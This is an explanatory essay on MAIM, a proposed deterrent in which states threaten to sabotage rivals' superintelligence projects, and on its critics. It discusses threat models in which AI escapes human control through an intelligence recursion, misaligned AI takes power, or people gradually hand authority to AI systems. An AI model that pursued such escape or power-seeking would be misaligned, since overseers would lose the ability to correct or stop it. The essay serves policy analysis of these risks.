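# Mutual sabotage as a deterrent against dangerous AI projects, and whether it makes conflict more likely

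## What is deterrence by mutual sabotage, and where did the idea come from?

Deterrence by mutual sabotage is a proposal for stopping rival states from racing to build AI far more capable than any person. Each state warns the others that it will disable any AI project it considers a grave danger to itself, by hacking the computers, cutting off their electricity or, at the extreme, bombing the site. A state that expects its project to be attacked has less reason to start it.

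The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out in their March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI systems, at the time. The paper uses "maiming attack" for any attack on a rival's AI project, from covert interference to a missile strike.

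### Deterrence, denial and punishment

In *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, defines deterrence as attaching a penalty to an action to make it less attractive. MIRI says this requires a red line, meaning the act or threshold that triggers a response, and a threat that the other side believes. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, define deterrence more loosely, as shaping other people's perception of risk to influence what they do. A vague threat is defective under MIRI's definition, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja count deliberate ambiguity among the tools of deterrence.

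A shopkeeper who locks the whisky in a glass cabinet discourages theft by making it likely to fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. A shopkeeper who instead leaves the bottles on an open shelf, under a camera and a sign promising prosecution, relies on deterrence by punishment. A thief may well manage to take a bottle, but the likely penalty outweighs the bottle's value.

Hendrycks used the power grid as a military example of deterrence when he spoke to the national security site Lawfare, in Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025). He said China could bring down an American grid without great difficulty, but the United States would probably do the same in return, and each economy depends on the other, so neither country attacks. This is deterrence by punishment, and nuclear weapons are its extreme case. Under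 mutual assured destruction (MAD), an attacker can expect to be destroyed in return, because enough of the victim's weapons would survive, on submarines for instance, to hit back. This retaliation is called a second strike. While both sides are sure they could carry one out, neither gains by shooting first.

Nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, but a saboteur acts before the rival has finished its AI system. The rival loses the project itself, so the threat is closer to deterrence by denial than to deterrence by punishment.

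The distinction between preventive and pre-emptive attacks also has some legal weight. A preventive attack stops a rival from becoming a threat later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981. A pre-emptive attack responds to one that the attacker believes is imminent, and states find it much easier to justify as self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja call maiming "preemption" and compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, which summarises the paper for general readers, uses the term "preventive sabotage". The Iranian comparison fits "preventive" better, since Iran had no bomb to launch. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that an AI project close to success is itself an imminent threat.

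### What the threat is aimed at

Superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including weapons research. Hendrycks distinguishes it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition but often means AI that can do the intellectual work of a typical person. He worries that superintelligence could undermine second strikes. AI might make it possible to find nuclear submarines anywhere in the oceans, and a breakthrough in missile defence could stop the missiles they fired. A state that alone had such tools might escape MAD and impose its will on everyone else. The paper's term for a lead of that size is a strategic monopoly.

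Hendrycks and Khoja think an intelligence recursion is especially likely to produce it. They use the term for fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors, and not for research in which AI assists people. In the Lawfare interview, Hendrycks gave the example of a company with about 200 researchers that acquires an AI capable of world-class research and runs 100,000 copies of it, each working a hundred times as fast as a person. The copies would nominally do the work of ten million researchers, 50,000 times the original staff. Progress would rise by less, because experiments would still have to wait for computer time, but a lead of a few months could plausibly become a very large gap. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most projections put months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence.

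The same process could also end in loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop the system. Hendrycks points out that the three most cited AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, all regard this as possible. The paper's central dilemma is that a state that builds superintelligence endangers its rivals if it keeps control and everyone if it doesn't, so rivals have a motive to interfere either way.

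They also have a physical target in the data centres where large models are trained. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. Thousands of specialised chips share the calculation and must exchange results constantly, so builders pack them together with fast connections and enough power to run them all. Hendrycks and Khoja say these buildings hold billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and are so large and give off so much heat that they can't easily be put underground. Hendrycks told Lawfare that disabling the nearby power plant would be enough to stop one. These vulnerabilities depend on current engineering, which can change.

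### From a moratorium to a standoff

The idea that a state might bomb a data centre to prevent a catastrophe reached a wide public two years before the paper. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote in TIME that he had refused to sign because the letter asked for too little. He expected superhuman AI, built under anything like current conditions, to kill everyone on Earth. He therefore wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He also wanted a limit on computing power that would fall over time and a record of every advanced chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

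Many readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky replied that he meant conventional ones, carried out even if the target country had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. His reply included much of the later deterrence argument. He wrote that if Britain, America and China came to believe that a large cluster in Russia might annihilate them, they would not let Russia finish it, even if stopping it risked nuclear retaliation and even if their belief were false. He argued that the worst outcome would be for Russia to assume they were bluffing, so they should announce their intentions well in advance. He named Osirak as a precedent. He did not expect any government to take up the plan.

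In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, gave nearly the opposite advice. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve commissioners approved, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a defence rating that would give the project national priority for supplies. It defined AGI as AI that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to what Hendrycks calls superintelligence.

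Hendrycks presented his paper partly as an answer to this plan. As he described it to Lawfare, America would extend its lead, build superintelligence and then tell every other country what to do. That goes further than the commissioners, who wrote of American "leadership", though a rival government might well read them as he did. He thought the plan would fail in practice, because satellites would spot a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert and people would notice if several hundred top researchers vanished. The American lead had also shrunk. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay in TIME that accompanied the paper, opens with the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model had startled Washington that January. Hendrycks said he also published when he did because AI was improving quickly at software engineering and science, and he wanted officials to find "something lying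 around" when they began to ask what to do.

The monopoly strategy is one of three that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject. Another is to place no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models, which they think would let dangerous capabilities spread to terrorists and hostile states. The third is a voluntary moratorium, which they reject because militaries want some of the capabilities that are meant to trigger a halt, and because no state could be confident that the others had stopped. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that wary rivals are unlikely to accept a halt without some way to detect and stop violations. This objection doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's moratorium, which would be imposed on countries that didn't join. MAIM also allows the use of force, but each state would act for its own security and, at least at first, wouldn't need a treaty.

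In place of those three strategies, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes one with three parts: deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. MAIM is the deterrence part. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips, model weights and weapons-related capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors, much as governments try to do with nuclear material. Competitiveness covers the military use of AI, domestic chip manufacturing to reduce American dependence on Taiwan, law for AI agents, and political stability as machines take over work.

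These parts conflict in at least one way. For nonproliferation, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter recommends guarding model weights like classified intelligence. But deterrence requires that rival powers can see and reach each other's projects, and Hendrycks told Lawfare that he was not urging companies to secure themselves against foreign states. He said this would take years, deprive them of talented foreign staff and probably make the standoff less stable. The two positions are compatible only if security can keep out criminals but not a superpower, which is hard to get right.

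### A forecast and a recommendation

Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell whether the paper predicts mutual sabotage between states or recommends it. In their essay, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, they examined only the prediction, and doubted it. Adam Khoja, Hendrycks's colleague at the Center for AI Safety, conceded in a reply that the paper could have been clearer, and stated the two claims separately.

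The descriptive claim, in his version, is that states can already watch and cripple any AI project that needs vast amounts of computing power in one place, and that they will have a motive to do so once a rival threatens to pull far ahead or seems likely to lose control of its AI. The normative claim is that states should preserve this mutual vulnerability as the technology changes. For example, they might agree to keep their chips concentrated or refrain from fortifying their data centres. Khoja later said that the September 2025 essay he wrote with Hendrycks perhaps argued for AI deterrence better than the original paper did.

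Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang state that they do not advocate attacks on AI projects. Hendrycks also told Lawfare that he was describing where the world might be later, not claiming that China already thought in these terms. According to the essay in TIME, which is more directive, the United States "must make clear" that a rival's destabilising project will provoke retaliation, and should build stronger cyberattack capabilities to back this up. The centre's sister organisation for advocacy, CAIS AF, urged the US administration to build its AI policy on the paper's three parts. It is consistent to recommend a threat while hoping never to carry it out, as nuclear powers have done for decades. But the threat works only if the state making it is ready to attack, so anyone who recommends the threat is also recommending that readiness. Yudkowsky wrote more bluntly of his own proposal that threatening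 force and never needing it is "not very morally distinct" from using it.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the two claims most clearly. It breaks the forecast into three steps and assigns each a probability. First, China will expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone builds superintelligence (70 per cent). If so, China will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (60 per cent). If that happens too, America will back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent). The probability of all three is about 25 per cent. These inputs are one analyst's judgement, and the second step is an odd measure of deterrence because it requires successful attacks, which excludes cases where the threat alone keeps America from racing.

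In Delaney's view, whether states *should* want such a standoff depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slower pace would help researchers make AI safe, and how one values a future shared with China against one that America dominates. People who disagree about these things will want opposite policies. Someone who favours MAIM would put data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and would not give them the strongest cybersecurity. Someone who would rather see America race would fortify the data centres and promise severe retaliation against anyone who attacks them.

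## How is the threat of sabotage supposed to stop a dangerous AI project?

The threat is supposed to work by changing what a government expects to happen to a project it has not yet finished, or not yet begun. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make the case in continuous prose, but it divides into five premises:

1. A state that builds superintelligence and controls it threatens the survival of its rivals.
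2. A state that builds superintelligence and loses control of it threatens its rivals too, along with everyone else.
3. Rivals who see this coming will try to disable the project before its completion.
4. Large AI projects are easy to disable and hard to protect.
5. A state that foresees all this will not start such a project, or will go more slowly.

### Why rivals would feel threatened either way

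If the builder keeps control, the danger comes more from the speed of invention than from any particular weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could field one breakthrough after another, faster than anyone else could respond. They add that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Delaney explains that such a promise would be hard to believe because international pressure normally helps hold a state to its word, and a state with overwhelming power could ignore that pressure. The United States might instead write a rule into its AI systems that they must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a successor without the rule. Delaney suspects that the US government would be reluctant to constrain itself this much.

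How much a rival has to fear depends on how far behind it is. Delaney thinks a country one week ahead would not win everything, and that China would probably keep its power if its AI stayed nearly as good as America's. Wildeford and Delaney had earlier objected that the two countries were only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply by pointing to the intelligence recursion. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", and argue that governments cannot base their security on the hope that the AI companies are wrong about this.

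Even a very large lead might not be enough to disarm a nuclear power. Delaney points out that governments can keep their nuclear command systems off outside networks, and that an attack that mostly succeeded could still leave dozens of warheads for retaliation. A dominant America might also decide that confronting China was not worth the lost trade and growth. These are good reasons to doubt that the leader would crush its rivals, but they are weaker reasons for the rivals to feel safe, and the argument depends only on the rivals being afraid.

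The danger from loss of control is different because the builder shares it. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion heightens this risk because people would supervise very little of the work. They write that even the builder's allies would have good reason to worry. But a government that took the risk as seriously as its neighbours did would have its own reason to stop, so foreign threats would add little. The threat of sabotage matters most when the builder is more confident than other governments that it can keep control, or thinks the potential gain justifies the risk.

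### From fear to restraint

The essay in TIME gives an example of how fear might lead to sabotage. If Beijing came close to a self-improving superintelligence before any American company did, the United States might rationally respond by threatening cyberattacks on Chinese data centres. Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would presumably reason the same way about an American project. Delaney thinks Russia may have a stronger motive than China because it has no other way to compete in AI.

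Critics have questioned whether governments would have the foresight to act like this. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that little foresight is needed, since intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and military cyber units already prepare attacks on it, even when the stakes are low. Governments would therefore have options ready, but their leaders might not recognise when to use them. In December 2025 Delaney noted that influential people in China were more likely than those in America to doubt that large language models would ever lead to superintelligence, so an American success could take Beijing by surprise.

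The five premises also leave two assumptions unstated. The first is that states closely monitor their rivals. Jason Ross Arnold, a critic of the argument, makes this a separate step when he summarises it in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), because nobody can stop a project in time without knowing how far it has got. The second is the last step in Delaney's forecast, that the state under attack would back down. If it kept building and retaliated, sabotage would lead to war instead of restraint.

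Besides exposed data centres, Hendrycks and Khoja point to two other weaknesses that make a project easier to disable. They say security at most AI companies is lax enough for a well-resourced state to get at their information, and the supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that powerful states could block it for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but it would have to divert time and money from research. Critics dispute whether an attack would set a project back for long enough.

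The final premise is that the prospect of sabotage would hold a government back. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organisation, object that a state loses roughly as much by giving up its project as it would if a rival sabotaged it, so the threat gives it little reason not to try.

A hypothetical example shows when the objection holds. A government values winning at 100, and its project costs 5. If sabotage works 90 per cent of the time, the project's expected gain is 10, which still exceeds the cost. Sabotage would have to work more than 95 per cent of the time before the project stopped being worth the money. If the government also suffered a penalty of 10 whenever sabotage succeeded, a 90 per cent success rate would be enough, because the average penalty of 9 plus the cost of 5 exceeds the expected gain. Denial alone therefore has to be very reliable when the prize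 is very large, and if sabotage is less reliable, deterrence also requires some punishment.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even against a state that races anyway. If rivals reserve their harshest threats for an intelligence recursion, a developer has a reason to choose safer methods. It also has to divert resources from research to protection. And if it fortifies its project while refusing all inspection and negotiation, other states learn that its intentions are hostile. This last benefit is the least certain, because a government might also refuse inspection to protect military or commercial secrets unrelated to a bid for dominance.

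Under mutual deterrence, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), both sides slow down their own AI projects. In an ordinary race, states also try to slow each other down, but each speeds up its own project.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder, an ordered list from mild to severe. MIRI says a ladder can be useful because it gives the state under pressure a chance to back down before the damage grows, and because an attacker who isn't sure mild measures will work can try them before deciding whether to go further.

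Espionage is the mildest measure and does not harm the project. An intelligence service finds out what a rival is building and how far the work has progressed, so that its government can judge whether there is anything to stop.

The next rung is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers interfere with a project to delay it or make the resulting system worse. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Secrecy spares both governments a public confrontation, but it also makes the sabotage a poor warning, since engineers may blame a failed training run on their own mistakes. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on identifying the attacker, because the risk of sabotage deters regardless of who is behind it. That is plausible for a government weighing its chances of finishing a project, but the government can hardly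 take an incident as a signal to stop unless it at least suspects foreign sabotage.

In an overt cyberattack, the attacker disables a data centre or its power supply and expects the rival to notice. Hendrycks and Khoja write that when talks have failed to establish what each side will tolerate, an early escalation of this kind can show that a rival has crossed a line.

Physical strikes on data centres or power plants are the last resort among direct attacks on a project. In the Lawfare interview, Hendrycks said such a strike would be extremely escalatory and that he thought it "pretty needless", given what cyberattacks could do.

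The top rung is broader hostilities, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI. MIRI points out that this changes the threat from denial to punishment, which strategists often regard as less stable. This rung could make up for unreliable sabotage, but it is therefore also the most dangerous.

Delaney's own list has finer steps, including the assassination of researchers, and goes up to the use of nuclear weapons. Delaney thinks each step is much less likely than the one below it. China would probably start with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate. Steady escalation might also convince an American government that had stopped taking China's warnings seriously because many past "final warnings" came to very little.

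### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to threaten each other's AI projects anyway, so they present the rest of MAIM as measures to make those threats more predictable and less destructive. The more stable forms of the arrangement would include verification and enforcement.

One way to keep sabotage from leading to war is to make each side's readiness to sabotage common knowledge, so that each government knows the other is prepared to act, knows that the other knows this about it, and so on. Otherwise the victim of a cyberattack on a data centre might mistake it for the start of a general war. For the same reason, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to discuss the escalation ladder in advance, as nuclear rivals discussed theirs. Hendrycks and Khoja would add continuing talks about red lines, in which governments tie their threats to specific national security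 interests.

The threat of sabotage deters only an opponent who cares about consequences. A terrorist group with a large stock of AI chips might not, so deterrence also depends on the nonproliferation part of the plan. The essay in TIME recommends tracking closely where the chips go, building limits into the most advanced ones, and giving the federal government powers to shut down illegal trade. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that the United States and China could cooperate on this, because neither gains from spreading dangerous capabilities to people with no instinct for self-preservation.

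Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to get better at cyberattacks so that they need missiles less. A cyberattack can disable a project without killing anyone, and a government may find it easier to accept quietly than an explosion on its territory. However, *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became highly resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable.

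Building data centres away from cities would limit the harm from an attack. Hendrycks compares this with "city avoidance" in nuclear strategy, the idea that each side should aim its weapons at the other's military bases rather than its cities. Distance matters even for an attack on the electricity supply, because a power plant that serves a data centre may also serve the homes around it. A state can take this step by itself, but it might not want to, because a rival will hesitate less to attack a data centre that it can destroy with few casualties.

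The request not to fortify data centres is stranger, because governments would have to leave something valuable exposed. The precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles. Each side accepted its own vulnerability in return for the other's. Similarly, if a state buries or heavily shields its data centres, its rivals may think it is preparing a bid for dominance and attack before the work is complete. Unlike remote siting, this measure makes little sense for one country alone, because a government that left its own projects exposed while its rival fortified would give up protection and get nothing in return.

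Attackers also need to tell dangerous projects from ordinary services, because the same kinds of chips can train a new model or answer questions from millions of customers. Hendrycks and colleagues want to reduce the risk that states will attack data centres that "merely run consumer-facing AI services". They suggest that states use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, perhaps carried out by AI systems. The idea is based on the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members make unarmed surveillance flights over one another's territory. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that the principle is to choose not to keep certain things secret, for the sake of stability.

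A joint off-switch would go further than the other measures by giving governments an agreed way to shut down a project that alarmed them, without hacking or bombing anything. It would also require much more trust, since each government would be giving foreigners some power over machines that its economy and armed forces might depend on.

### How the standoff is meant to end

Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the standoff will hold off destabilising projects, and the conflict they would cause, "for some years", until states can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify. Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend it to last for decades. While it lasts, countries would go on competing in other areas, and Hendrycks gives robotics, chip manufacturing and drones as examples.

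The threat of sabotage is supposed to lead to cooperation by appealing to governments' self-interest. Inspection systems are expensive and intrusive, and Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect governments to hurry to build them without a strong reason, which the danger of sabotage would provide. A government that wants to avoid attacks on its data centres can let inspectors confirm that the centres are harmless, and the same inspections could later support a formal agreement. Other states would put pressure on those that were reluctant to cooperate.

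Superintelligence would still be the eventual goal. Hendrycks and colleagues envisage a slow intelligence recursion supervised by several states, which would accept very little risk and share the benefits. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that this would come "much later on". The arrangement would, in principle, remove both dangers that were supposed to provoke sabotage, because no state would gain a monopoly, and slower work under closer supervision would leave more chances to notice that people were losing control.

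In Delaney's version of the plan, America and China improve their AI together while each remains able to sabotage the other. Delaney also asks whether this arrangement could last for years or decades without some country secretly rushing to build superintelligence. If governments can't confirm that their rivals are complying, each has a reason to cheat first. Deterrence also doesn't settle questions such as who would supervise a joint project and how its members would divide the benefits. A government that expected a poor share might prefer to risk working alone.

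### Seven conditions for deterrence

MIRI's April 2025 essay provides a way to test the whole scheme. It draws on earlier deterrence research, including Michael Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence*, and illustrates the terms with American efforts to prevent a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. America wants to prevent a large-scale attack, and the implicit red line is the start of one. The threat is possible military intervention and severe economic harm.

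In MAIM, the American and Chinese governments each make the threat and face it. Each wants to deter the other from pursuing a project that could upset the balance of power. Hendrycks's example of a red line is an intelligence recursion involving thousands of AI systems. The gains from such a project are much harder to pin down than in the case of Taiwan, because they range from permanent dominance to merely avoiding destruction by a reckless rival.

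MIRI lists seven conditions for deterrence to succeed:

1. A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The state making the threat can monitor the red line and detect a violation accurately.
3. It can communicate clearly where the red line is.
4. Its capability is credible, meaning that the other side believes it has the technical means to carry out the threat.
5. Its will is credible, meaning that the other side believes it would act despite the cost to itself.
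6. The threatened cost outweighs what the other side expects to gain from the unwanted action.
7. The other side takes costs and benefits into account when it decides what to do, even if its reasoning is imperfect.

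## Which AI risks is it meant to reduce, and which does it leave alone?

All seven conditions assume an unwanted action that one state can name and another can avoid. Many of the harms people fear from AI don't come from such an action. A terrorist might use a model to design a pathogen, a system might behave in a way its makers didn't intend, or competition might push careful people to take risks they would otherwise avoid.

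### Accident, misuse and structure

In 2019 analysts usually divided the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, most clearly out of malice, and accidents were harms from systems that behaved in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this left out structural risk, in which a technology creates danger by changing people's situation and incentives. They gave the example of Europe's railways before the First World War, which worked as designed and were not misused. Interlocking timetables meant that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which some historians think helped turn defensive decisions into a general war.

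Misuse, accidents and structural risks suggest different remedies. To prevent misuse, a government might change a malicious person's motives or cut off their access to the technology. To prevent accidents, it might seek more careful or more competent engineers. A risk is structural if changing any one person's behaviour would leave it much the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

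Real cases often fit more than one category. When a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018, investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

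Online commenters on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* disagreed about how to classify negligence. A disaster that nobody intended, but that someone should have prevented, seems to fall between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas calling a disaster "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. This difference matters for deterrence because there has to be someone to threaten.

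Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe three ways that people could lose control of AI, one in each category of risk. A society could gradually hand its decisions to automated systems that it can no longer do without (structural), a rogue actor could release AI agents to do harm (intentional), or an intelligence recursion could go wrong (accidental).

### Which remedy for which threat

*Superintelligence Strategy* matches each part of its plan to one of these routes and to one other threat:

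| Part of the plan | Route to loss of control | Other threat |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Intelligence recursion | Destabilising superweapons |
| Nonproliferation | Unleashed AI agents | Terrorism |
| Competitiveness | Erosion of control | Shifting economic power |

Deterrence therefore covers only two of the six threats, both from a large project that a rival might be able to watch and attack. The fear of superweapons is partly structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had already argued that if AI made second-strike forces seem insecure, even a defensively minded government would feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. The resulting war might not involve AI systems.

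The RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr reads the plan more broadly. In his 2026 essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he lists all three parts but calls MAIM the "linchpin". He takes Hendrycks and colleagues to be offering it as a way of "mitigating all three dangers", meaning military domination, terrorism and loss of control. The table supports a narrower reading, because it leaves terrorism and two of the three routes to loss of control to other remedies. Mazarr's reading is easier to defend if he means that the parts depend on one another. For example, it would be hard to keep chips away from terrorists without some order among the major powers.

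Mazarr's criticism is weaker against the narrower version. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields. He argues that biology and strategy involve too much chance and interaction for intelligence alone to bring quick results, and that people would still have to validate discoveries and manufacture goods. He therefore worries less about one sudden shift of power than about a growing series of separate emergencies, such as an engineered pathogen, a cyberattack on infrastructure or a model that causes harm spontaneously. Threats between states to destroy each other's AI industries would not prevent these emergencies. Hendrycks and colleagues could agree about the pathogen and the cyberattack, which they propose to address through nonproliferation.

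They would still disagree about whether a recursion could put one country far ahead of the rest. If Mazarr is right that it couldn't, deterrence loses most of its purpose. But he concedes that perceptions matter as much as reality here, so governments that expected a sudden leap might still attack.

### How a threat could prevent an accident

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that threats of sabotage could help prevent an accident, even though nobody intends one, because a race changes how much risk leaders will accept. During the Manhattan Project, some physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's scientific leaders, set the acceptable chance at three in a million. Leaders who think that losing an AI race means subjugation might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control. Even 10 per cent is more than 30,000 times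 Compton's limit. If sabotage made it impossible to win by rushing, leaders would have less reason to take that risk.

A formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps explain why a race has this effect. It starts with a nuclear standoff, in which a state is considering a first strike. The strike has a probability π of disarming the enemy and winning a prize worth V. If it fails, retaliation costs the attacker D. There is also a fixed cost, I. The state is indifferent between striking and waiting when

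πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, or V = [I + (1 − π)D] / π.

Suppose the strike has an even chance of success and the fixed cost is 5. If the attacker would lose 100 to retaliation, the prize must be worth more than 110 to justify the attack. If it would lose 1,000, the prize must be worth more than 1,010. Fear of disaster therefore deters the attacker, and the deterrent grows stronger as retaliation becomes more certain.

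This restraint disappears in the model's race to AGI. A state that waits does not make a global catastrophe any less likely, because its rival goes ahead anyway. The expected harm from a catastrophe therefore doesn't affect the choice between racing and waiting, and a leader could believe that AI might kill everyone and still see no reason to stop.

Reliable sabotage would change that calculation, because a state could wait without leaving its rival free to continue. Suppose any completed project carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and sabotage stops a rival's project 60 per cent of the time. A state that holds back and relies on sabotage then faces a 4 per cent risk instead of 10 per cent. That is much lower, but still more than 13,000 times Compton's limit. The argument that sabotage prevents accidents therefore depends on how well sabotage works, as does the argument that it prevents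 domination.

People might also accept a high risk for reasons other than rivalry between states. In September 2026 Hendrycks published an essay called *Suicidal Compassion*. AI Frontiers, which he edits, summarises it as a warning that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a cosmos filled with blissful AIs. A developer with that goal would want to continue even without foreign competition.

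### Would a slower pace be safer?

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the most detailed case that slowing down would help, in *Against racing to AGI*. They call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm, and they describe five such risks from advanced AI:

- AI systems with goals contrary to human values take power.
- A person or group uses obedient AI to dominate the world.
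- A country starts a preventive war to stop a rival from obtaining AGI.
- Repeated disruption weakens society until it collapses.
- People gradually hand over power to AI systems that each do as they are told.

Technical work on alignment, which aims to make AI act as its designers or users intend, would by itself remove only the danger of a takeover by misaligned AI. Removing the other dangers also requires political agreements, laws and institutions, which take time to build no matter how fast computers improve.

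Racing also makes technical safety research less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI remains safe while its capabilities stay within the range that developers know how to handle. Tests can show developers that they are approaching the limit, but this helps little if competition prevents them from stopping. Researchers also have less time to study AI at each level of capability, half as long if progress is twice as fast.

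They use a small table of payoffs to show how these arguments change the incentives. In the usual account of a race, each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing then gives a higher payoff whatever the other country does, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner might not be able to dominate the loser. They raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, mainly because cooperation brings benefits of its own. The result is a stag hunt, in which a country does best by holding back if it expects the other to hold back, and by racing if it expects the other to race. Only the order of the payoffs matters, so a reader who thinks the winner would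 dominate the world could restore the original dilemma by raising the payoff for racing alone above 5.

A credible threat of sabotage could help in a stag hunt by making each country more confident that the other won't race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are nevertheless undecided about deterrence. They think it would prevent a race only temporarily, because better algorithms and chips would eventually make very large data centres unnecessary. Deterrence might also make AI less safe. Rivals could come to rely on AI systems that police and counter each other, and people who build a system to prevail over a powerful adversary have a reason to make it seek power. However, governments would probably train AI to favour their own interests with or without MAIM. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also can't say whether a standoff or a race carries the higher risk of nuclear escalation. They firmly recommend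 international cooperation. Deterrence might give governments more time to arrange it, or might create hostility that makes it harder.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are harsher. They work on MIRI's technical governance team, and they compare a world of mutual sabotage threats with three alternatives. In the first, countries build the means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide and eventually use them. In the second, the US government races for control of AI, and in the third, private companies carry on under light regulation, much as they do now. Barnett and Scher rate each world for four kinds of catastrophe, where "lock-in" means that harmful values or a global dictatorship become permanent:

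| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

In the judgement of the two analysts who made these ratings, threats of sabotage carry less risk of misuse and loss of control than light regulation but more risk of war, partly because the threats themselves may create structural pressure to strike first. Someone who fears losing control of AI more than war could therefore prefer the standoff to every option except a halt. Barnett and Scher, however, call every option but the halt "reckless and dangerous". They regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon, so they consider even a medium risk of it unacceptable.

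The low rating for misuse is the most questionable because it depends on security that stops terrorists but not rival states. Barnett and Scher list whether projects will have such security as an open research question. If terrorists did get in, the standoff could carry high risks of both war and misuse.

### Harms that sabotage threats would miss

Gradual loss of control gives a foreign government nothing to sabotage. If banks, hospitals and ministries come to depend on AI that they no longer understand, no single data centre is responsible, and rival countries may be making the same mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues address this problem in the competitiveness part of their plan, where it fits awkwardly. The laws they propose for AI agents could help people keep authority over those agents. But the same part of the plan encourages military use of AI, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify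 competition as one reason people would hand over power to AI.

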